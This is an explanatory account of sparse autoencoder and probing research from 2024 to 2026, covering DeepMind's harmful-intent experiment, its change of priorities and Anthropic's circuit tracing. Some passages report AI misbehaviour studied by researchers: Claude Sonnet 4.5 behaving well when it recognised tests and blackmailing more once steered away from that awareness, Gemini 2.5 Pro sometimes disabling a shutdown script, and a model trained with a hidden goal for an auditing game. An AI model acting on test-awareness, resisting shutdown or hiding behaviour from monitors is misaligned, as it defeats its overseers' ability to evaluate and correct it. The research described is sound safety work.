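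The team tried retraining the SAEs from scratch on chat data alone and fine-tuning the existing ones on chat data. Both helped, by about the same amount, and neither caught up with the dense probe. It also varied the fine-tuning:

- starting from SAEs trained on the base model instead of the chat model;
- starting before the original training had finished, so that the total amount of training matched;
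- resetting some of the latents, in case existing concepts had already taken all of them;
- mixing the probe's own training prompts into the SAE's training data, which should have favoured the SAE.

None of these made a clear difference. The team acknowledged that its set-up might be too noisy to show small improvements.

Fine-tuning considerably improved the best single-latent probe, which in some cases came close to the dense probe. According to the summary, fine-tuning closed only about half the gap.

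The team also scored the fine-tuned SAEs on automated interpretability. Fine-tuning with reset latents could lower this score compared with the original chat SAEs, even though it improved probing. The team suggested that the reset latents had trained for less time than the ones they replaced, and that the old latents raised the score even if they were useless for this task.

It also changed that score to weight each latent by how often it fires. Researchers usually take a plain average over all latents, which hides bad latents that are active all the time. Suppose 99 latents each fire on 0.1% of words and score 0.9, and one latent fires on every word and scores 0.1. The plain average is 0.89. The weighted average is 0.17, which better describes what someone would see when looking at the active latents on a typical word.

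### What the reconstructions lost

The team also trained probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, to test whether the SAE preserves the information a classifier needs. This isn't a practical method, because anyone who has the reconstruction also has the original activations.

A linear probe on the reconstruction can use every latent at once. Since x̂ = Df + c, a probe with weights w gives the score

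w · x̂ = Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ) + w · c

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i. Each latent therefore gets a weight of w · dᵢ, and no limit applies to how many of them count. If this probe does worse than one on the real activations, the shortfall can't come from restricting the probe to a few latents.

Smith and colleagues reported how far each reconstruction probe fell below a probe on the real activations:

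| Source of the reconstruction | Training prompts | Test prompts of the same kind | OOD prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| SAE fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss is negligible on familiar prompts, but for the original SAE it is 27 times as large on out-of-distribution prompts. If the dense probe scores 0.999 on out-of-distribution prompts, the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction scores about 0.951, and the probe on the fine-tuned SAE's reconstruction scores about 0.960.

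Among 1,000 randomly chosen harmful-harmless pairs, the dense probe would therefore rank about one in the wrong order, the original reconstruction probe about 49, and the fine-tuned one about 40. An AUROC of 0.95 is much worse than the dense probe's near-perfect ranking.

By this measure, fine-tuning recovered 0.009 of the 0.048 lost, or about a fifth. The "about half" in the summary presumably refers to the probes on latents.

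The team took the loss as a sign that SAEs discard information relevant to harmful intent. That is the natural reading, but the information could still be in the reconstructions, and the probe trained on them could have learned a direction that doesn't transfer. All the probes fit the training prompts almost perfectly, so the training data did little to favor one direction over others that fit equally well. Training a probe on reconstructions of the OOD prompts themselves would help distinguish the two explanations. A near-perfect score would mean that the information had survived.

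### The question mark

The SAEs were useful earlier in the project, when the team was checking its data. In an early version of the dataset, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The team then found that all the harmful examples were instructions, and only Alpaca, the source of harmless prompts, contained questions. A classifier could separate many of the prompts by question marks alone, which would bias it towards labelling harmful requests "harmless" when they were phrased as questions. The datasets also differed in other formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets, so the team made their formatting the same before running the main tests.

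Cleaning the data helped the dense probe too. A dense probe trained on the uncleaned data would presumably have learned the same cue, just as Anthropic's classifier on raw activations had learned a formatting shortcut the previous autumn. Some of the dense probe's out-of-distribution performance may therefore be due to the SAEs. Smith and colleagues noted that this slightly biased the comparison against SAEs.

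The team was unsure whether it would have found the problem without SAEs. In one part of the post, it thought it could plausibly have found the cues without them, given more time. In another, it doubted that it would ever have noticed the question marks with linear probing alone, unless someone had inspected the data by hand. Kantamneni and colleagues had already exposed flaws in other datasets with simple methods that didn't use SAEs. Reading a few dozen prompts from each source would probably also have revealed that one contained questions and the other didn't. The SAEs saved time, which is useful but a much smaller benefit than the team had hoped for.

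The team noted that the cue is in the data rather than the model, so a researcher could use an SAE on a small open model to check a dataset and then train a classifier on a larger model that has no SAE.

### Four explanations

A probe can learn three kinds of pattern from its training data. Noise holds only for the training examples. Spurious correlations, such as the question marks, also hold for new prompts from the same sources, but not elsewhere. The true signal holds everywhere. Both kinds of probe were nearly perfect on new prompts from the familiar sources, so noise was not the problem. The SAE probes must have relied more on spurious correlations or found less of the true signal. Smith and colleagues offered four hypotheses about why.

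Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The team had assumed that a few latents would be enough to detect it, such as those for danger, violence, profanity and phrases typical of people who mean harm. If that is wrong, a probe on only a few SAE latents would fail even if the latents matched the model's concepts exactly. The team considered this a possible fundamental problem, because people want to detect concepts like harmful intent whether or not they are simple for the model. Alternatively, the concept might be fuzzy and depend on the labellers' judgement, but then the dense probe should not have transferred so well to data from other sources.

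The SAE could also be learning simple concepts badly. A latent can look right but cover only part of its concept. For example, the "living room" latent in the parallel study mostly missed the phrase in French.

The SAE may also lack some of the directions the probe needs, forcing the probe to approximate them with the available latents. Anthropic's SAEs lacked latents for many concepts that Claude had clearly learned, and Korznikov and colleagues later found that most SAE designs missed the great majority of the known directions in artificial data.

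The last hypothesis is that SAEs represent spurious patterns just as well as real ones. The question-mark latent, for example, was clean, easy to interpret and strongly predictive, so a method that picks latents by how well they separate the training prompts would choose it early. Limiting a probe to a few latents makes it simpler, but doesn't make it more likely to use a prompt's meaning than its punctuation.

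The team guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. Better SAEs might close the gap if current ones learn concepts badly or miss them, but not if harmful intent is not simple. If spurious latents are the problem, a person could remove them before training the probe, but the team had in effect already done this by cleaning the data.

The reconstruction probes could use every latent, so a concept that needs many latents should not have hurt them much. Their poorer performance out of distribution therefore suggests that missing or distorted directions were at least part of the problem, provided that the information really was absent from the reconstructions.

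### Whether an ideal SAE should have won

After the experiment, Smith and colleagues were less sure of their prediction and wrote that they were "a lot more confused" about whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe out of distribution.

Nanda wrote on X that he still thought a complete and crisp decomposition should have done better. Marks, another interpretability researcher, disagreed. He expected that even if an SAE split activations perfectly and completely into understandable latents, sparse probes on it might still not generalise much better than dense ones. In his view, the experiment tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. This idea might have been true, but it is not specific to SAEs or even to neural networks. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the latents and decide which ones the classifier may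 use.

Nanda replied that he would have been content if the SAE had lost by a small margin. The large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAEs were poor. He added that his own team disagreed about how much weight to give this one experiment.

A reader of the post raised a related objection, that the model's concept of harmful intent might match the benchmark's almost entirely but differ in borderline cases. An SAE that captured the model's concept perfectly would lose points wherever the two differ, while a dense probe would fit the benchmark's concept directly. The reader suggested testing SAEs on predicting the model's own behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request, where the model's concept is the relevant one.

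These objections are good reasons not to read the result as proof that latents don't match the model's concepts. They matter less to someone building a monitor, who needs the developers' definition of harm rather than the model's. The dense probe also shows that the model's activations contain enough information to apply that definition, at least on these prompts.

### How far the result reaches

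The test was stronger than most of the earlier comparisons in some respects. The team had a clear prediction, and the result contradicted it. The team published both together, so outsiders have only its word that the prediction came first, but researchers have little reason to invent a prediction that makes their own method look worse. The team used the same layer and the same cleaned data for both kinds of probe. It also put considerable effort into improving the SAEs and very little into the baseline, which should have favored the SAEs.

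The experiment's main weakness is its near-perfect baseline. The dense probe scored 0.999, so an SAE could at best match it. The experiment could show that SAEs are unnecessary for this task and how far they fall short, but not whether they would help on tasks where linear probes fail, which is where a new method would be most valuable.

The high score may also mean that the task was easier than it looked. The team describes adding jailbreaks only to harmful prompts, so in its data a jailbreak was itself a sign of harm. A probe that recognised jailbreaks could have ranked many prompts correctly without detecting whether the request was harmful. The OOD set included harmless prompts that sounded harmful, which would have caught cruder shortcuts, such as reacting to any violent word.

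Later studies found weaknesses in such probes. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that classifiers counting short word sequences detected malicious prompts about as well as probes did, and that the probes had learned instruction patterns and trigger words. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests were tested on an independent dataset and flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. An alarm threshold set on one dataset also failed to carry over to another. A probe with an AUROC of 0.999 can therefore raise too many false alarms in use.

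This weakens the team's more optimistic conclusion that developers could already use linear probes in many practical ways for monitoring that takes little compute. It doesn't strengthen the case for the SAE probes, which ranked the same prompts less accurately.

The experiment also covered only one concept in one model family. Other tests broadly support its result. Kantamneni and colleagues had found no out-of-distribution advantage for SAE probes on eight datasets, and Smith and colleagues cited an Apollo Research study in which linear probes outperformed SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

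A month after DeepMind's post, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI reported more mixed results in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They used a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with about 512,000 latents, which they had fine-tuned on conversations but not on their test tasks. They trained classifiers to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. SAE probes with max-pooling did better than ordinary probes on most of these tasks when the test data resembled the training data, but they did worse on film reviews when examples were scarce.

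Tillman and Mossing then tested the harassment and violence classifiers on unfamiliar data, moving from English to other languages and between single messages and longer conversations. In two of the four cases, SAE probes generalised worse than ordinary ones, mainly when the training data was in English. The ordinary probe used only the last token, so part of the SAE advantage may come from using the whole text, as it did in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. Tillman and Mossing got the most dependable gains without an SAE, by asking the model whether the passage contained the concept and training a linear probe on its activations at the end of the question.

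Outsiders can rebuild much of DeepMind's experiment because the model, the original Gemma Scope SAEs and most of the prompt collections are public, and the team identified the jailbreaks and innocent tasks it used. They can't reproduce the exact OOD scores because the OOD set included internal data. The report was not peer reviewed. The team published it seven months after Gemma Scope and 11 months after the gated SAE paper, and was not forced to by outside criticism. The team ran the test to decide whether SAEs deserved further investment, but this result was not its only reason for making them a lower priority.

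## March to December 2025: DeepMind's change of priorities and the objections to it

Along with its results on harmful intent, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that, for the moment, it would give lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), meaning research on how they work and how to improve them. Smith and colleagues wrote that they would keep SAEs as one of their tools, and that they did not consider SAEs useless or want everyone else to stop working on them. But they no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability, and they suspected that the field had invested too much in the method.

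The verdict also covered transcoders and crosscoders, two methods related to the SAE. A transcoder learns to reproduce what an MLP computes instead of rebuilding one set of activations, and a crosscoder works on several layers at once. The experiment on harmful intent had tested neither method, so this part of the verdict was a prediction.

The team planned to compare versions of a model to find what had changed, to study models that researchers had trained to deceive, and to interpret models that reason at length before answering. It might return to SAEs if it found an important and tractable line of work, or if someone made real progress on the main problems with SAEs.

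### Why the team decided

Smith and colleagues found their probing result disheartening but "not enough to pivot" on its own. They had three further reasons.

The team also cited negative results from about the same time in Kantamneni and colleagues' study of probing, Farrell and colleagues' study of unlearning, and AxBench, which tested steering. Members of DeepMind's team had supervised the first two projects, so only AxBench was independent of the team. But those supervisors had spent a year building SAEs and had good reason to hope for better results.

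SAEs also had defects that better training had not removed. A latent's weak activations often make no sense. Training can merge two concepts into one latent, and many concepts have no latent. Latents tend to have low sensitivity, meaning they stay inactive on much of the text that fits their description.

Finally, the team knew of only a few positive results with clear comparisons, such as Tilde Research's work on regular expressions, and thought most of the tasks involved were niche or contrived. It put little weight on any single failure, because nobody yet knew which tasks suit SAEs. But it reasoned that if SAEs were a large step forward, people should have easily found tasks on which they beat simpler methods. It also saw some promise in using SAEs to remove concepts from image generators, audit models, and suggest hypotheses about labelled text.

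The strength of this last argument depends on how hard people had looked for successes. Researchers had spent most of 2024 improving reconstruction, and Kantamneni and colleagues had found only a handful of practical tests, positive or negative. Successes were therefore scarce partly because there had been few attempts.

Smith and colleagues advised SAE researchers to spend less time on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on finding out why SAEs fail at downstream tasks, but did not advise them to stop. Their example of good work was the Matryoshka SAE, which arranges its latents in nested groups and requires each group to reconstruct the activations on its own. The smallest group has only a few latents, so they tend to represent general concepts, and more specific latents are less likely to represent those concepts in their place. The team thought that this modest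 change had substantially reduced absorption.

### How long the correction took

The delay depends on the starting point. Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024, describing SAEs as a kind of microscope for seeing inside a language model. Counting from the team's earlier claims and recommendations gives longer delays. The last column shows the delay to December 2025, when the team published a longer account of what had gone wrong.

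| Starting point | Date | Months to March 2025 | Months to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paper on a one-layer model | October 2023 | 17 | 26 |
| DeepMind's advice to study activations with SAEs, after its factual recall project | December 2023 | 15 | 24 |
| DeepMind's gated SAEs | April 2024 | 11 | 20 |
| DeepMind's Gemma Scope | 31 July 2024 | almost 8 | 16 |

The 11 months from the gated SAE paper seem the fairest measure of the team's own speed, because the team made its first full claim for an improved SAE in that paper.

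The team wanted to know whether SAEs deserved more of its time, and this prompted both the experiment and the decision. Outsiders can check most of the studies behind the decision, because those used public models and SAEs, but the decision also rests on the team's judgement of what else it could do, which they can't check in the same way. The post was mostly well received. A moderator of LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, added it to the site's curated selection and praised the team for reporting negative results and for changing its mind by about the right amount.

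### The argument with McGrath and Marks

Some interpretability researchers objected on X. Tom McGrath, a co-founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, said he was attached to the goal rather than the method, and preferred to talk about "interpreter models" instead of SAEs. He was excited about interpreter models because they learn without labelled examples, which he called the only way to learn something new.

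Nanda replied that researchers had originally hoped for more than that from SAEs. They had hoped SAEs would reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent each one crisply, and account for everything in a model's activations. He still thought the first hope was promising. The team had tested the other two, and the claim that SAEs can discover concepts is weaker than all three hopes together.

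Sam Marks of Anthropic argued that the team had tested neither of those two hopes. He saw the sparse probes as a test of how classifiers generalise, and thought even a perfect SAE might fail it. He was glad to have the result, but thought it was a mistake to present it as a limit of SAEs rather than of interpretability in general. He also thought researchers had chosen practical tasks poorly, often picking ones where interpretability had little chance of helping.

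Nanda agreed that the choice of tasks could be much better and asked for suggestions. He stressed that no single experiment had changed his mind, and admitted that it was awkward to announce an overall judgement alongside just one piece of the evidence for it, which was more emotionally vivid than the rest.

Marks accepted that much of this evidence was reasonable, but thought that some of it supported a different conclusion. Poor reconstruction and fuzzy latents are problems with SAEs in particular. When a simple method matches an SAE, however, the task may have been easier than it looked, so that the SAE's earlier success proved less than people thought. Alternatively, fewer tasks than people thought may need interpretability of any kind. Marks did not count a linear probe as interpretability if people use it only as a classifier and never examine the direction it finds. By that standard,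 DeepMind's result on harmful intent is stronger evidence against interpretability as a whole than against SAEs.

He had recently revised his own views because of three such baselines, two of which weakened his own work.

Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which they trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and then challenged other researchers to discover it. SAEs helped to reveal the goal, but semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, also worked well on the training data. That data included the documents that had planted the goal. Nanda's team later pointed out that these documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate search. Marks took the success of semantic search almost entirely as evidence against the need for interpretability, since it doesn't involve looking inside the model.

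The second baseline affected SHIFT, a method for removing a misleading cue from a classifier. Suppose, in an invented example, that every surgeon in a set of biographies is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier trained to tell the two professions apart can score perfectly by reading "he" and "she", and will then fail on female surgeons. SHIFT deals with this in three steps:

1. Find the SAE latents that the classifier relies on.
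2. Have a person judge which of them concern gender rather than profession.
3. Switch those latents off and classify with what remains.

Unlike most methods, SHIFT doesn't need any examples of female surgeons. But deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks concluded that the task was easier than he had thought, and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. He kept the underlying argument, because he knew of only one other approach that could remove a known cue without examples where the cue suggests the wrong answer. Deleting words would presumably fail for cues spread through the whole text, such as writing style.

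The third baseline came from Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that linear probes can also expose flaws in a dataset. Marks thought this mostly gave credit to other interpretability methods instead of SAEs, because Kantamneni and colleagues did examine what the probe had learned.

Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the DeepMind post, largely accepted the wider conclusion. He had become less optimistic about interpretability in general, and since the first experiments had worked mainly on evaluations and on other uses of model internals. He also thought SAEs, including the cross-layer transcoders Anthropic had published that day, were still producing too little for the field's investment, though he called the transcoders exciting.

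Rajamanoharan, who had helped invent gated SAEs, compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without being told what the groups should be. He thought such methods were good for a first look at a model or dataset but inconsistent, with odd omissions and boundaries that a person has to correct. Once someone has a hypothesis, he thought, a supervised method will probably do better. He was unsure whether SAEs were the best way to generate hypotheses, because some alternatives need no access to a model's internals and no expensive upfront training. He still considered interpretability worthwhile, since simple methods that explain today's models may not work on later ones.

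Marks agreed with most of this, and granted that people who had seen SAEs as a step towards a complete and accurate account of a model needed to change their minds substantially. He had never expected such an account. He thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already.

The remaining disagreement was about what interpretability is for. Marks thought only about 35% of its value lay in discovering unexpected problems, and most of the rest in overseeing a model's reasoning when no data can isolate the part that matters. For example, a model that reports its own beliefs gives the same answers as one that reports its user's beliefs whenever the model and user agree. One reader doubted that this problem would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

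By the end of the year, DeepMind's team was relying on examples of the kind Marks had described. In one, a project the team had supervised, every training example contained a misleading cue and the researchers could not change the data. They kept the model from learning the cue by removing the corresponding directions from its activations during training.

### The team's account at the end of 2025

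Nanda described the wider change in an interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in July 2025 and published in September. In Wiblin's summary, Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, because researchers would not understand models deeply and reliably before companies deployed very capable ones. Nanda had once expected a small chance of an enormous benefit and now expected a large chance of a moderate one. SAEs had been the field's biggest bet and had not met its early expectations, though he still saw uses for them.

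At the start of December, Nanda and his team set out their new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They dropped the aim of reverse-engineering whole networks and proposed that each project start from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI. The researchers would then find a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. A proxy task is good if success at it would convince them that they had come closer to the goal. It can also mislead them. For example, a lie detector that only catches models that openly plan to lie would score well on an easy test but miss a model that lies more carefully.

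The team used its own SAE research as the main example of work without such tasks. It wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" and would have progressed much faster if it had measured usefulness instead of the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. It had started on SAEs hoping to get an interpretable version of any activation, but six months after Anthropic's October 2023 paper, it felt it had learned little about whether that was possible. It had shown that SAEs still worked on larger models and had reduced their error, but nobody could say what a lower error meant or how low it had to be. In a talk that week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) dated the unproductive period to the first half of 2024.

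The gated SAE paper of April 2024 falls within both periods, and its main claim was about the trade-off that the team now considered a poor guide. But the admission is slightly too harsh, because in the same month Conmy and Nanda published their test of steering with SAE latents, a practical task with a simpler method for comparison. Steering worked for anger and gave poor results for weddings. So within six months of Anthropic's paper the team had tested whether SAEs were useful, but it didn't follow up the mixed result with a larger test.

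The team concluded that SAEs are good at finding unexpected things, but worse than simpler tools at detecting or changing a concept that is already known. For example, the team had predicted that sparse probes would generalise better to unfamiliar data, and they did not. But two researchers under its supervision, while using SAEs to study false answers, found latents that seemed to show whether the model knew anything about the person or thing in a question. Steering with these latents could make the model invent an answer when it didn't know, or claim ignorance when it did. The team also mentioned a study in which SAE classifiers seemed better at detecting personal information, though not on text that was entirely in English.

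The team now advised researchers to try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model. It had done this itself after reports that some models resist being shut down. In one test, a model was given a series of maths problems and could disable a script that would switch it off before it finished them. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did so, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Nanda had suspected a real safety problem. Rajamanoharan read the model's written reasoning and found that it was trying to finish the maths and seemed confused about which instruction mattered more. When the team told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority, it always complied. The team ended the project without using interpretability tools on the model's activations.

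This broadened the team's field to include any work that uses a model's internals, even just to monitor or steer it, and any work that explains a model's behaviour, even without looking inside it. In March, Marks had argued that strong results from simple methods should lower people's estimate of interpretability as a whole. With its new programme, the team came close to accepting this.

The team acknowledged that others, including Casper, had reached many of these conclusions earlier. It particularly thanked Rohin Shah, a co-author of the March post, for being right about many of the points well before the rest of the team.

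### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's leading example of the new approach was an experiment by Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, such as blackmail, and the rate of such behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it thought it was being tested.

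To get around this, Lindsey's group used the subtraction that researchers had long used for steering. They took the model's activations on a prompt implying that it was in a test and subtracted those on a prompt implying that it was talking to a real user. They then reran the tests with the resulting direction removed from the model's activations, and the model now misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

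According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the best direction came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better. Nanda's team admitted that in 2024 it would have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract concept like this one. The result contradicts that prediction, although nobody had written it down at the time.

The example covers only one concept in one model, and outsiders can't repeat it because Anthropic does not release the model's weights. The 8% figure might also be too high. If the direction contained some misaligned concepts as well as the idea of being tested, removing or reversing it could itself have caused the bad behaviour. The team thought this unlikely, but said that such experiments need to check for it.

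The example also fits the team's advice less well than it first appears, because Lindsey's group did not begin with a proxy task. The group steered the model towards thinking that it was in real use to see what would happen, and noticed that the model blackmailed people more often. Steering with several other directions stopped the model from *mentioning* tests without changing how often it blackmailed people, so a score based on such mentions would have been a poor guide. Lindsey told Nanda's team that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a finding, but not very helpful while looking for one. Nanda's team reported this difference itself, and suggested that Lindsey's group could explore freely because it was among the first to study each new Anthropic model.

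### The case for complete understanding

Some readers thought the team had given up too much. One argued that people can rarely say in advance what a major discovery will be good for, and that Newton and Darwin would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to prove useful within ten years. The team had already conceded that this might be true, and its members disagreed about how much open-ended research to do. It answered that most interpretability researchers already preferred such work, so a few more should move away from it. A long-standing critic of the field thanked Nanda for writing the post, saying that "most people pivot quietly", and claimed that the outcome had been foreseeable for years.

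Four days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI gave the fullest defence of the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he presented as his personal opinion. He compared simple methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a partial and often misleading picture. He said a proper debugger quickly shows a programmer which assumptions were wrong. He also argued that future AI will probably be very different from current models, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

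Gao disagreed that the ambitious approach lacks a way to measure progress. One of the tests he proposed replaces a network's real activations with ones predicted from written descriptions and checks whether the network still works. OpenAI's neuron project, on which he had worked, made only limited use of this strict test in 2023.

According to Gao, the strictest tests give every existing method a score of zero, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. He thought the field should reward rigour more, because few people want to publish a more rigorous explanation that looks no more impressive than an earlier one.

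As evidence of progress, Gao compared a 2022 explanation of how a model performs a simple language task with his own group's recent explanations of tasks about as complex. The 2022 explanation needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLPs, while his group's needed only half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favors the newer method because his group trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers explained an existing one. Gao acknowledged this difference and expected to be able to extend the method to existing models.

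One reader replied that a person can't fully understand a large model, because the model has absorbed too much of the detail of the world. Even confident partial answers are difficult, because when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate and hide what the disabled part did. The reader added that if the aim is only to answer particular questions more reliably, it isn't clear how that aim differs from the pragmatic approach. Another reader defended ambitious work by arguing that if developers train a model to stop setting off a simple monitor, the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead. A deeper understanding might let them find and fix the cause.

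Nanda's team and Gao agreed that some people should keep pursuing full understanding, but they disagreed about how to judge that work. The team wanted to evaluate ambitious methods by their results on practical tasks, like any other methods, while Gao wanted to measure the quality of the explanations directly. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, another post from that December, argued that each side was right about something important but had also missed something.

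A further objection, from 2026, is that judging interpretability by task scores will eventually crowd out work aimed at understanding models. Methods that look inside a model take more resources than methods that don't, and under the pragmatic approach both have to compete on the same tasks. Only projects that raise a score will survive, whether or not they explain anything. A project that taught researchers a lot about a model but scored lower than a well-written prompt would end.

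The team had partly anticipated this by allowing tasks that measure understanding, such as finding a hidden goal or predicting which small change to a prompt will alter a model's behaviour. Such tasks reduce the problem but do not remove it. In the Sonnet experiment, the steering direction raised the score the researchers cared about even though they had only a limited idea of what was going on inside the model.

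### Gemma Scope 2 and probes for Gemini

Nine months after making SAE research a lower priority, DeepMind released a much larger collection of SAEs. Its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), published on 19 December, announced SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. To produce them, DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. The company believed this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory.

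The release of Gemma Scope 2 was consistent with the March decision, since the team had said it would keep using SAEs and was providing tools rather than studying the method. In the technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) said they were responding to a surge of outside research with SAEs, but noted that a full set of SAEs is still resource-intensive compared with probes or steering vectors. In a forum post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team repeated that fundamental SAE research remained a lower priority and said it hoped others would find the tools useful. The company's announcement was more enthusiastic, calling the tools a microscope with which researchers could see what models are "thinking about".

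In the new collection, the team also applied lessons from its failures. This time it fine-tuned the SAEs for chat models on the models' own conversations, as it had recommended in March, and adopted the Matryoshka method it had praised then.

Another change came from an unfinished experiment in the March post. Some latents are active on more than a tenth of all words and often seem to have no clear meaning. The standard penalty in DeepMind's SAEs does nothing in particular to prevent them, because it depends only on how many latents are active on average. The team tried this penalty instead:

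penalty = λ Σ fᵢ (1 + fᵢ / f₀)

Here fᵢ is the share of words on which latent i is active, and f₀ is the frequency at which the second term becomes as large as the first. Suppose that in one set of ten latents, each is active on 2% of words, while in another set, one is active on 11% and the other nine on 1% each. Both sets have 0.2 active latents per word on average, so the old penalty is the same for both. With f₀ at 10% and λ at 1, the new penalty is 0.24 for the first set and 0.33 for the second, so training favours the first.

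The new penalty removed most of the very frequent latents but made reconstruction slightly worse. The team was not sure that this was an improvement, because the frequent latents might have had a meaning not yet understood, or the penalty might have split each one into several rarer latents that were just as hard to interpret. When a reader raised similar doubts, one author replied that the team would probably have checked the idea further if it had been continuing with SAEs, but thought it better to publish than not. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues kept a penalty on the number of active latents and added a second one aimed at the frequent ones.

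Google also acted on the March report's more hopeful finding, that linear probes were accurate and needed little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026) describes using probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes need far less compute than having a second language model read every prompt, because Gemini has already computed the activations they use.

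The probes were cost-effective but fragile. Those trained on short inputs failed on very long ones, which are common in real use. Training on long inputs helped, but it cost more than ten times as much for similar results. The researchers had also not fully solved the problems of jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations.

The March experiment could hardly have revealed the weakness on long inputs, because Smith and colleagues had avoided jailbreaks that added a lot of text to a prompt. Longer prompts slowed down their work. Their probe's near-perfect score out of distribution therefore came from tests on new jailbreaks and new kinds of request, which didn't include the change in length that caused the later probes to fail.

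## March 2025 to autumn 2026: limits Anthropic published with its newer methods

On 27 March 2025, in the same month that Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, Anthropic published its most ambitious use of related methods. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to follow the steps a language model takes from a prompt to its next word. A long part of the paper covers what the method cannot do and includes prompts on which it failed. Over the next 15 months, the team reported further faults in its tools while continuing to build on them.

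### How circuit tracing works

Because a transcoder imitates what an MLP computes, researchers can use it to work out how one latent affects another in a later layer, which an SAE doesn't show directly. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the activations at one layer and adds to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The approximate output at layer 3, for example, is

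ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the latents that read at layers 1, 2 and 3, and each D is a table of weights. Training lowers the reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, much as it does for an SAE.

The team trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model, with up to 10 million latents, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, with up to 30 million. It then replaced each model's MLPs with the latents to make a "replacement model". For the research model, the replacement's most likely next word matched the original's 50% of the time. That test covered only words that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match on ordinary text is probably better.

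Because the copy goes wrong half the time, the team corrects it separately for each prompt. If an MLP outputs 10 at some point and the latents add up to 9 (invented numbers), the team adds an error term of 1. It also freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on earlier words, at their values in the original. The corrected copy gives exactly the original's output because the team built it to, so the match is no evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way.

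An attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected copy on one prompt. Its nodes are the active latents, the words of the prompt, the error terms and the possible next words. An arrow's strength is the value of the earlier node times a weight, and the arrows into a latent add up to its value before the threshold. Suppose a latent that promotes the word "DAG" receives 2 from a latent for "DA", 1.5 from a latent for acronyms and 0.5 from an error term. Its total is 4, and the eighth that comes from the error term is unexplained.

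The researchers check a graph by changing latents in the original model and seeing whether the effects match the graph. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph showed some latents working out the last digit and others estimating the size of the sum. When the team reversed the latents for the final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the estimated size and added 9 + 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, reversing the latents for the 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The team told readers not to rely on such arithmetic.

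The team also traced the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport that Nanda and colleagues had studied in 2023. The graph separated a path that called for the name of a sport from one that led from the player to basketball. It did not break down how the model gets from the name to the sport, which the DeepMind team had been unable to explain. The Anthropic team grouped the latents for "Michael", for the full name and for other celebrities with some polysemantic ones, including one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

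### What the graphs leave out

Frozen attention caused the clearest failures. Given a text about visiting Aunt Sally that ends with "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier. It leaves out the interesting step, in which the model looks back to the word that followed "Aunt" the last time. Researchers had explained that step in small models years before, so the team called its result a kind of regression. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" mainly to a latent that is active on words following "(b)", without showing how the model knew that 1945 was right. The team had to investigate further by hand to find latents that seemed to mark the correct answer. It had found many prompts on which frozen attention made the graphs "essentially useless", and said that it had chosen case studies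 where attention mattered less.

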